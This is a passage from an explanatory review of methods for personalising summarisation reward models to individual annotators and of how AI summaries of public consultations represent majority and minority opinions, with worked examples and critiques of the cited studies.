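The model gives A an 82% chance of choosing the longer summary and B a 35% chance, though it uses the same two numbers to represent each summary for both annotators. To add a new annotator, a developer can keep $\psi$ fixed and learn only that person's weights.

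Park and colleagues prove that sharing $\psi$ reduces the data each person has to supply, but not to zero. In the worst case, no method can reduce one annotator's error faster than $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons that person has made. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons from that person, however many other people contribute. The guarantee for their method also assumes that annotators' weights differ enough to cover all $k$ directions. The TL;DR comparisons may well not meet that condition, because OpenAI trained and selected its annotators to judge alike.

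A cheaper version sorts annotators into clusters, with one set of weights per cluster. Each annotator joins the cluster whose model gives the highest probability to the choices they actually made:

$$c(i) = \arg\max_{k} \sum_j \log P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)$$

Here $k$ stands for a cluster. More clusters can match individuals more closely, but each one then has fewer choices to learn from.

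Li and colleagues put the personal part in front of the text. A language model reads each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their system learns extra embeddings for each annotator and places them before the Reddit post, as if the post began with ten invented words that described the reader. Annotator $i$'s embedding is

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_i$ is the annotator's own adjustment. The system trains the summariser directly with DPO, using the loss

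$$\alpha\, L(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\, L(e_0)$$

$L(e)$ is the DPO loss when $e$ precedes the post in the model's input. The term with $e_0$ trains the model to work with the common embedding, which is used for readers who are not in the training data. There is no separate reward model, but the summariser's probabilities imply a score for every summary, so researchers can test how well these scores predict choices.

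Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use an older idea from psychology, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The system places texts and summaries in a space, and scores a summary by its distance from the annotator's ideal:

$$r_i(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_i)\rVert^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k$$

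The points $p_k$ are prototypes that all annotators share. The weights $w_{ik}$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, determine how much each prototype contributes to person $i$'s ideal. If summaries differed only in length, one prototype might be 15 words and another 45. Someone halfway between them would want 30 words, and would choose a summary of 35 words over one of 20. No mixture of the two prototypes could represent someone who wanted 60 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

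### A test with invented tastes

Li and colleagues tested their method on TL;DR posts and summaries, but replaced the annotators' choices with simulated ones. They took the ten annotators with the most comparisons and relabelled the data so that seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. The training set had 23,299 comparisons. The table shows how often each model predicted the simulated choices in new comparisons.

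| Model | All ten | The seven who choose longer | The three who choose shorter | Annotators not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| An embedding per annotator | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Embeddings mixed from five clusters | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Embeddings mixed from two clusters | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

A program that always picked the longer summary would have been right about 68.5% of the time for the ten annotators, and no model with a single set of scores could do better. The single model was less accurate than that, presumably because the contradictory labels made even the majority's simple rule hard to learn. The personalised models did much better than 68.5%, which was possible only because they received the annotator's identity as input. They lost this advantage on annotators absent from the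 training data, because a new annotator might agree with either the majority or the minority, and the common embedding doesn't indicate which.

This simulated population contained exactly two kinds of people, yet the version with two clusters did little better than chance for the minority, and its accuracy varied a lot among the three. So if clustering doesn't help with real annotators, the training may have failed to find groups that do exist.

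The trained summariser wrote longer summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although it had seen no empty summaries in training. Li and colleagues had predicted the empty summaries and count them as a success. If someone always chooses the shorter of two summaries, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinitely large preference for shorter summaries, and the shortest possible summary is an empty one.

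Even readers who like short summaries will find some too short. Someone who chooses 25 words over 40 might ideally want 25, 15 or 10, and choices between summaries of ordinary length can't show which. An ideal point could represent a preference for exactly 15 words, but fitting it would require examples of that person rejecting a summary for being too short. Before tailoring summaries to someone's taste, a developer should therefore collect comparisons that include some summaries that take that taste too far.

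The test was also easy, because a program that counted words and stored one fact about each annotator would have predicted every choice. The experiment shows that embeddings can capture a strong, consistent difference in taste, but it can't show whether OpenAI's annotators differed in this way.

### Tests with the annotators' real choices

Park and colleagues used real choices by the five annotators with the most comparisons, sampling 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for testing. A version of their model that trained only the final layer performed worse than one that also trained the upper part of the language model. With LLaMA3 8B, the larger of their two language models, the versions with individual weights and with two clusters both predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than one model for everyone (p < 0.006).

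This is the clearest positive result from real annotators, but its size is uncertain because the paper's text gives the significance test without the accuracies. Each method had only three runs. If the test compared those runs, it shows that the gain was not due to random variation in training, but not that there would be a gain with five different annotators.

Chen and colleagues also used the annotators' own choices, and found that personalisation barely improved prediction. Their model correctly predicted 61.4% of choices with one prototype, which assumes that everyone has the same taste, and between 61.3% and 61.5% with two to ten prototypes. In a smaller test on the ten busiest annotators, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

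The method can detect differences in preference when they exist. In a test with pictures, the researchers kept people's real choices but tinted some of the images to match, so that half the people seemed to prefer blue tints and half red. A model with several prototypes then predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a model with one taste. However, their model for summaries used a small, general-purpose program to represent the text, and it was less accurate than OpenAI's own 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 65.8%. It may have missed differences that a more accurate model would detect. Park and colleagues' poor results with a frozen language model also suggest this.

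In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (January 2026), Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha report a small gain from clustering annotators. They used a release of the dataset with about 179,000 comparisons, many more than the 64,832 OpenAI described in 2020. They learned an embedding for each of 21 annotators, split the annotators into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. A single model for all 21 was right 52.1% of the time, while the group models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

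All three figures are close to chance, so the models had barely learned what makes a summary good, let alone what makes it good for a particular group. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary and give no margins of error. They also don't report how the single model did on each group, so one group's choices may have been easier to predict.

The similarities between annotators' embeddings, which they take as further evidence of groups, look like chance. When each embedding had eight numbers, the most similar pair they list had a correlation of 0.80, which is about what the most similar pair among 21 random lists of eight numbers would typically reach. With 16 numbers, the size they used for the groups, the highest correlation they list is 0.45, lower than the maximum of about 0.6 that random lists would typically produce.

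The largest test so far, *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, August 2026), studied federated learning, in which each person's data stays on their own device. Each device trains a copy of the model and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. The paper's method, FedGD, looks for groups of people with similar preferences, then trains one shared model, drawing equally on each group so that a large group can't dominate. Each person's copy of the shared model then trains a little longer on that person's choices alone.

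They tried this on the real choices of 34 of OpenAI's annotators. The table gives the average accuracy before and after 240 steps of personalised training, for a language model with half a billion parameters and Gemma-2B, which has about two billion.

| Starting point | Small model, before | Small model, after | Gemma-2B, before | Gemma-2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's data only | 51.2% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
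| One model, data pooled centrally | 58.1% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| One federated model | 60.8% | 63.0% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| A federated model per group | 59.1% | 57.1% | not given | not given |
| A blend of group models | 60.9% | 57.0% | not given | not given |
| FedGD | 60.6% | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

FedGD was the most accurate method with both language models, but its lead was small. Out of 1,700 test comparisons, 50 per annotator, it got about 24 more right than the ordinary federated model when using the small language model and about 15 more when using Gemma-2B, based on a single training run each. FedGD's accuracy with the small model also varied between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is the spread that chance would produce with 50 comparisons per person if every annotator were equally predictable.

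Training a separate model for each group gave worse results, which conflicts with the gains from clustering in the other studies. With so few annotators and such small differences, it's hard to say which result is the exception.

Kim and colleagues also ran FedGD on 40 simulated people, who wanted answers to be elementary or advanced, and humorous or serious. When the groups were equal in size, the shared model began at 49%, because opposite preferences cancelled out, and reached 95% after ten steps of personal training. The shared models for OpenAI's annotators began between about 60% and 71%, so these annotators had much more in common, and hundreds of steps of personal training added at most four points.

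### How much of the gain is taste

A reward model given extra training on one annotator's comparisons may improve because it learns more about summaries in general, rather than about that annotator's taste. This is more likely if the model is as far from fully trained as some of these models seem to have been. One check would be to give each annotator's copy the same amount of extra training on somebody else's choices. If it improves just as much, the improvement does not come from learning the annotator's taste.

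Another check is whether a personalised model does better than any single model could. Two of OpenAI's annotators agreed on 72% of the training comparisons they had in common. A perfect single model, which always picked the more popular summary, would match an individual annotator's choice between 72% and 83% of the time. The figure would be 83% if every pair of summaries divided people to the same degree, and 72% if people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

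The highest accuracy quoted above for real annotators is 72.4%, so a better shared model might do as well as any of the personalised ones without knowing who was choosing. This was not possible with the simulated annotators, for whom a single model could score at most 68.5% and the personalised models scored 91%. In Kim and colleagues' study, replacing the small language model with Gemma-2B improved FedGD's final accuracy by eight points, far more than personal training added to Gemma-2B. All these language models are small by 2026 standards, so the shared part can probably still be improved.

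The identifiers could also help for reasons unrelated to taste. Different annotators may have been given summaries from different models, so a personalised reward model could learn what sort of summaries an annotator usually saw.

The pairs that several annotators judged would avoid this problem, because everyone saw the same two summaries. When annotators disagree on such a pair, a shared model has to make the same prediction for all of them. A personalised model that could identify who chose which summary would have learned something about the individual annotators. If it could also do this for pairs it hadn't trained on, the natural explanation would be that the annotators have lasting preferences.

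Even a perfect test on this dataset would be weak evidence about ordinary readers. Chen and colleagues attribute their result to OpenAI's strict criteria, its selection of annotators, and the small number of people who made most of the comparisons. That explanation fits the small gains, although their weak text representation could also account for their own result. If Park and colleagues' gain reflects taste, some differences between annotators remained after training, and untrained people would presumably differ more.

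Some evidence comes from such people, though not about summaries. Li and colleagues applied their method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. They compared it with ordinary DPO, which also received each person's background and stated preferences. In 76 test cases from 20 people, the personalised models won 62% to 66% of the time. However, GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each user, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Half of the 20 people had supplied no training data, so the models had no personal embeddings for them.

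### When everyone gets the same summary

A newspaper may need one summary of an article for all its readers, even if it knows what each of them likes. It could still learn a score for each person, and then combine the scores by a rule it has chosen openly. Park and colleagues describe a family of such rules:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

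$N$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ controls whose scores matter most. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary average. Large negative values give nearly all the weight to the least satisfied person, and large positive values give it to the most satisfied.

Suppose seven of ten readers score the longer summary of the beach date at 3 and the shorter at 1.5. The other three score the longer one at 0 and the shorter at 2.

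| $\alpha$ | Longer summary | Shorter summary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ (least satisfied reader) | 0.00 | 1.50 | Shorter |
| −1 | 1.09 | 1.63 | Shorter |
| 0 (average) | 2.10 | 1.65 | Longer |
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.68 | Longer |
| $\infty$ (most satisfied reader) | 3.00 | 2.00 | Longer |

The average favours the longer summary because seven people gain a lot from it. The shorter summary wins when $\alpha$ is low enough, because everybody finds it tolerable. Park and colleagues say that the family meets six conditions for fair aggregation, including a preference for more equal scores when the total is the same. Only negative values of $\alpha$ meet that condition.

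These rules are difficult to apply to scores learned from choices, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to all of one person's scores changes none of their predicted choices, but it can change who counts as least satisfied. If the three readers who like brevity had 5 added to their scores, they would give the longer summary 5 and the shorter 7. The lowest score would then be 3 for the longer summary and 1.5 for the shorter, so the rule that protects the least satisfied reader would pick the longer one, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

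One of Park and colleagues' theorems deals with this by assuming that everyone's scores have the same lower limit. A developer could enforce such a limit, but there is no way to tell from people's choices whether it makes their scores comparable. The average avoids this problem because the extra points go to both summaries equally. But it still gives more influence to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more, because the differences between their scores are larger than for people who choose erratically.

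The researchers trained summarisers on TL;DR posts with five values of $\alpha$, combining scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence, not scores for different people. They print the resulting summaries for five posts but don't report any ratings of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the choice of rule would affect readers who disagree.

Rules that protect the least satisfied person also give that person a lot of power. Park and colleagues illustrate this with annotators who divide 100% between two options according to how much they like each. Suppose one annotator gives the shorter summary 60% and the longer 40%, and all the others give them 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest share anyone gave each summary, 20% for the shorter and 40% for the longer, and rescales these to total 100%, giving 33% for the shorter and 67% for the longer.

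Suppose the annotator who likes the shorter summary exaggerates, and reports about 87% for it and 13% for the other. The lowest shares become 20% and 13%, which rescale to 60% and 40%, the split that annotator wanted. The same exaggeration would work against any number of others. With a plain average of ten people, the annotator could raise the shorter summary's share only from 24% to 28%, even by reporting 100% for it. A simple majority vote on one pair gives annotators no reason to lie, since voting for the summary they like less can only help it win.

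Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge annotators for their effect on everyone else. If $P_j$ is what annotator $j$ reports, $A$ is the combined result, and $d$ measures how far apart two sets of shares are, annotator $i$ pays

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, A) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

The first sum is the other annotators' total distance from the actual result. The second is their total distance from the result that would suit them best if annotator $i$ were left out. If the combined result minimises everyone's total distance, telling the truth is each annotator's best strategy, whatever the others do. Auctions use the same principle. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company such as OpenAI could build it into annotators' pay.

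An annotator like OpenAI's who prefers short summaries is probably more likely to hide that preference than to exaggerate it. OpenAI's annotators had no obvious stake in how the summariser turned out, but they had a reason to agree with the researchers, because agreement helped decide who stayed on. The charge could add to that pressure, because annotators pay only when their answers change the result, even if they are disagreeing honestly.

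## Summaries of public opinion, judged by the people they summarise

When a government asks the public about a policy and thousands reply, officials will mostly read a summary, and respondents can say whether it includes their own views. Readers of a news summary may disagree about what it left out, but the article isn't about them. Respondents also have more to lose from an omission. If the summary leaves out someone's objection to a tariff, officials may never hear it, whereas a reader of the beach-date summary misses only one detail if the bicycle is left out.

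If 90% of the replies make the same point, a summary that makes only that point may satisfy 90% of the people who replied. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), early research on bias checked whether summaries reflected the social groups in the source, and newer work also checks whether they cover the range of opinions. Checking opinions directly avoids guessing what people think from their social group.

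### Ten questions for the American public

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such summaries, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, and each person wrote an opinion on one question. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed the person's life. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, produced 750 summaries from samples of ten or more opinions.

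Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six people to each. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- **Representativeness:** does the summary reflect the annotator's own perspective?
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information does it provide?
- **Neutrality:** is it balanced and unbiased?
- **Policy approval:** would the annotator approve of policymakers using it to make decisions?

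They also compared it with a second summary on the same scales.

These annotators came from the same public as the people whose opinions were summarised, but were not those people, so a low rating can result from which opinions were sampled rather than from a flaw in the summary. A view that 5% of the public holds will be missing from a random sample of ten opinions about 60% of the time. An annotator with that view would rightly say that the summary didn't reflect it, even if the model had summarised the ten opinions perfectly.

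Annotators may also have trouble judging the four scales separately. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers about divisive political issues. They said whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair or biased, how well it summarised the issue and whether it included their own view. The ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers treat them as one measure of approval influenced by ideology. If Zhu and colleagues' annotators judged the same way, a high neutrality score may partly mean that the annotator liked what the summary said.

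### A model that predicts the ratings

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how well a summary of 300 opinions represented each one, but measuring this would take far more ratings than they could collect. They therefore trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict the ratings. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1. They trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 annotators' answers and tested it on the other 900.

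To train on ratings and comparisons together, they put both on a scale from −1 to 7, then converted it to 0–1. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so one point on the annotators' scale equals 0.125 on the judge's.

The table shows rank correlations with people's answers. It includes GPT-5 for comparison, with five examples of human ratings in its prompt. The last column covers two questions that were not in the training data, one on phones in schools and one on flexible working.

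| Scale | GPT-5, original questions | Trained judge, original questions | Trained judge, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Policy approval | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The trained judge beat GPT-5 on every scale, but a correlation of 0.47 still leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. It is hard to say how much better a judge could do. The six people who rated each summary all had their own opinions, so the data don't show how closely two people with the same opinion would agree. The drop on new questions is more worrying because it suggests that much of what the judge learned was specific to the ten topics, and that a government consulting the public on another topic would need to collect new ratings first.

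The researchers then had 18 language models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions per question, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion that went into it. Averaged over the four scales, GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were within 0.008 of it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, came last with 0.550. The gap between first and last is about 0.6 of a point on the annotators' scale.

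None of these models is current, and the ranking among them is shaky. The published margins of error, around 0.004, don't include the judge's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of the original five summarisers for representativeness with people's ranking. The correlation was 0.60, which a random ranking would match or beat about one time in six. A model with 1.7 billion parameters also slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Perhaps the small model was as good, but the judge may also miss much of what separates a good summary from a mediocre one.

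*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as finding that the summaries depended on the order in which the models read the opinions, but the study's latest version does not support this. Its tests with two models and up to 1,000 opinions showed no consistent advantage for any position in the order, although its introduction still lists order bias among the results.

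### Who counts as a minority

For their test of minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on the tariff question and 1,000 on the AI question. They identified minorities in two ways.

One way the researchers identified people with minority opinions was to ask participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. They counted those who answered "yes" as a minority and grouped those who were unsure with the majority.

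The other way to identify minority opinions was to look for unusual text. A program gave each opinion an embedding, which placed opinions with similar meanings close together. The researchers sorted the tariff opinions into positive, negative and neutral, and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each group, they measured how densely opinions were packed around each one and compared this with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. They labelled the 10% that were most isolated by this comparison as minority opinions.

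Models summarised all 1,000 opinions, and the automatic judge scored the summaries for representativeness. The table shows how much lower the scores were for minority opinions than for the rest.

| Minority | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual text | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Self-reported minorities scored lower with every model, and unusual opinions scored lower with most. The largest gap was about two thirds of a point on the annotators' scale, and the smallest about a sixth. The researchers also looked for unusual opinions in all ten original sets of 300 and found an average gap of 0.036, compared with about 0.001 when they picked people at random. Random groups should show no gap, so the 34-fold difference the researchers stress is a poor measure of how badly minorities fared.

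The participants never saw the summaries, so these are the judge's predictions of how well represented they would feel. The models' prompt was for an overall summary of the comments, with any statistics given as percentages, and included no instruction to cover minority views. The gaps therefore reflect the models' default behaviour, and a prompt with instructions to include less common views might shrink them.

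It is also unclear what self-reported minority status measures, because it depends on participants' guesses about what the whole country thinks, which can be wrong in either direction. One participant who claimed minority status was unsure about the tariffs and wanted more data, as did many others. Another, who described using AI to talk about trauma without fear of judgement, felt alone. A participant who used AI to help brew kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't claim to be in a minority. Feeling outnumbered still matters, because people who feel that way may be less willing to speak up or trust the result, but a summary that omits their view has not necessarily omitted a rare one.

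Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overlooked these opinions because their writers expressed them less confidently. The result could also come from the judge's training data. If hesitant people in that data gave lower ratings to all kinds of summaries, the judge would predict low ratings for hesitant opinions even when a summary covered them well.

The two methods mostly picked out different people. On tariffs, only 9% of the people picked by at least one method were picked by both. The overlap is low partly because the groups were small. If the study's other overlap figure, 1.8%, is a share of all 1,000 participants, then 18 people were in both groups. Two groups of the same sizes chosen at random would share about 12.

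Neither method identifies the most obvious minority, the people on the less popular side of the tariff question. The researchers searched for unusual text within each side, so they found people with odd reasons for a view that might be very common. They had recorded each person's position, so they could have compared the two sides' scores directly.

A lower score for rare opinions doesn't prove that a summary is unfair. A short summary can't match 1,000 opinions equally well, and trying to make it do so could mislead readers. *WARP* (2026), a project on answering questions about what a community thinks, includes instructions for an automatic judge to treat equal weight for a 10% minority and a 70% majority as misleading. Somebody has to choose a rule for how much room a minority should get.

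### Two points for ten people

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several such rules. The algorithms use records of who approved of what to pick a few of the participants' own statements to show, rather than writing new text.

Suppose a council asks ten residents whether to close a street to cars. Seven are in favour and three are against, and the council's summary has room for two points. The residents vote on four statements:

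| Statement | Approvals from the seven | Approvals from the three |
|---|---|---|
| Close it, so children can play safely | 7 | 0 |
| Close it, so the street is quieter | 7 | 0 |
| Keep it open, because the shops need passing trade | 0 | 3 |
| Whatever happens, build a car park nearby | 3 | 2 |

Hafid and colleagues measure how well a selection of statements meets several democratic criteria. The simplest is the share of people who approve of nothing in it. Consensus measures how well any one statement is accepted across all groups. They find each statement's approval rate in the group that likes it least, and take the highest of these rates. The coverage gap measures how far the selection is from the opinions it leaves out. For each omitted statement, they find the selected statement with the most similar votes and calculate the share of people who voted differently on the two. The gap is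 the largest of these shares. Redundancy is the fraction of the selection that repeats something already there. In this example, two statements count as repeats if the same people approved of both.

| Points shown | Approve of neither | Consensus | Coverage gap | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and quiet | 30% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safety and shops | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safety and car park | 10% | 43% | 0.4 | 0 |

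A summary made of the two most popular statements, safety and quiet, leaves out all three opponents of closing the street. Combining safety and shops gives everyone something to approve of, but each statement has support from only one side. The car park statement has some support on both sides, so including it raises consensus, but one opponent then approves of nothing in the summary, and the summary no longer shows that anyone wants the street open. An official who read only that version might conclude that the residents had agreed to close the street and were now discussing parking.

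Justified representation, a condition from the theory of voting, sets a minimum size for a group with a claim. With $n$ people and $k$ points, the size is

$$\frac{n}{k} = \frac{10}{2} = 5$$

For ten people and a two-point summary, the condition is that if at least five people all approve of some statement, at least one of them must approve of something in the summary. The three opponents are too few to qualify, so even a summary containing only safety and quiet meets the condition. With four points, the minimum falls to 2.5, and at least one of the three would have to approve of something in the summary. By the same rule, a 10% minority in a consultation has no guarantee until the summary has ten points.

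*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a balanced version, because a single popular statement can satisfy the original condition and leave the rest of the selection unconstrained. The balanced version assigns each person to one statement and spreads people evenly across the statements. The selection fails if at least $n/k$ people would all reach some level of agreement with one statement, and none of them reaches that level with their assigned statement. In the example, all three pairs pass. With safety and shops, two supporters of the closure have to be assigned to the statement about shops, which the rule allows because two is fewer than five. The assignment also shows that this pair gives half the space to 30% of the residents.

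A written summary has an advantage here because it can include the numbers. "Seven residents want the street closed, mainly so that children can play safely; three want it open for the sake of the shops" fits in two points, and the council can see from it how large the minority is.

Hafid and colleagues tested their algorithms on six questions about protest, each with between 105 and 307 American participants. They focused on two questions where five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of people without one they approved of. No algorithm was best on every criterion. Picking the most popular opinions represented people about as well as picking at random, or worse. Maximising consensus did better, but it requires knowing people's political leanings. The researchers' own algorithm, which adds a preference for variety to the balanced rule, typically left the fewest people out when selecting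 two or three opinions.

Participants had voted on only a few of each other's opinions, and a model had predicted the remaining votes, so some people counted as represented because of predicted votes. The main results held up in a second dataset with complete votes, but each of its groups had only five opinions, so few that choosing among them hardly requires an algorithm.

The criterion for comparing political groups could also hide the problem it is meant to reveal. Hafid and colleagues calculate the share of unrepresented people in each group and take the median. They prefer this to the worst-off group's share, which a worst-group loss would use, because one very dissatisfied group can dominate that figure. But participants chose among five political leanings, so the median is the third-highest share, and two groups could be completely unrepresented without changing it.

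*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that every such rule enforces a particular idea of representation. Participants can at least read an explicit rule and object to it. A language model asked for an overall summary makes the same choices without stating one.

### The case for asking those summarised

People whose opinions are being summarised can notice distortions that outsiders would miss. A shopkeeper who wrote that a closure would ruin her would see that "some residents worry about trade" understates her objection, though an outsider might think it covers the opponents well. In social science, returning findings to participants is called "member checking". *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* says that qualitative researchers widely regard it as one of the most powerful ways to make results trustworthy.

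In the best-known experiment of this kind, participants judged statements about their own group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from members' opinions and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher, according to the study's abstract in the Civic Tech Field Guide, so who judged made little difference to the overall verdict. The machine's and the mediators' statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.

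Participants in the experiment could check much more of a summary than their own part. In the experiment's citizens' assembly, groups had four or five members, who also voted on one another's opinions. But someone who contributes one opinion out of 300 can't tell whether a summary is right that 62% support a policy, or whether anyone made the argument in its third paragraph. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* makes this objection to member checking in general, arguing that participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that combine many people's answers and remove the context.

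Participants might also reward a summary for taking their side, but Stray and colleagues' results are encouraging. When an AI answer gave one paragraph to each side of an issue, average approval differed by less than 5% between the sides. People's approval was, on average, less than 10% lower than for an answer that argued only for their own side. Most people evidently don't mind reading the other side's case, at least in an answer that doesn't claim to report what they said.

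Approval can also be too easy to win. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated policies on behalf of simulated people. The simulated people were so easily satisfied with written policies that the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one meant less for another. Real people may be harder to please, but a vague summary could still win their approval. Asking participants to name something important that the summary left out would be a harder test than asking whether they approve.

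In the budget exercise, 746 real people rated being represented by an agent above giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Only they can say whether they felt fairly treated, so their ratings are good evidence of that. The ratings don't show whether the agents represented everyone else accurately.

Even if every participant judges honestly, an average of their ratings can favour leaving a minority out. Suppose people in the majority give a summary 5 if both its points are theirs and 4 if only one is. People in the minority give it 5 if one point is theirs and 1 if neither is. If the minority's share is $m$, the average rating for leaving it out is higher when

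$$5(1-m) + m > 4(1-m) + 5m$$

which means when $m$ is below 20%. With three opponents out of ten, the average favours including them, by 4.3 to 3.8. With five out of a hundred, it favours leaving them out, by 4.8 to 4.05. As with the rules for combining reward scores, other ways of adding up the ratings would protect the five. The simplest precaution is to publish the ratings separately for people with each view.

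Outside judges are better placed to check the summary as a whole, provided they read all the opinions or a large random sample. They can count how many people held each view, look for claims that nobody made, and check whether the summary's emphasis matches the counts. Zhu and colleagues' annotators were also outsiders, but they were less useful for this purpose because they were asked to judge a summary against their own opinions. Outsiders with views on tariffs aren't neutral either, but their counts are easier to check than their impressions of balance.

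It therefore makes sense for the people summarised to judge whether the summary states their view correctly and what it omits, and for outsiders to check the proportions and the facts. These judgements will sometimes conflict. One participant out of 300 may complain that their argument is missing, while the outsiders find that nobody else made it, and both may be right. Organisers can prepare for this by deciding before the consultation how many people must share a view for the summary to include it, and telling participants the number.
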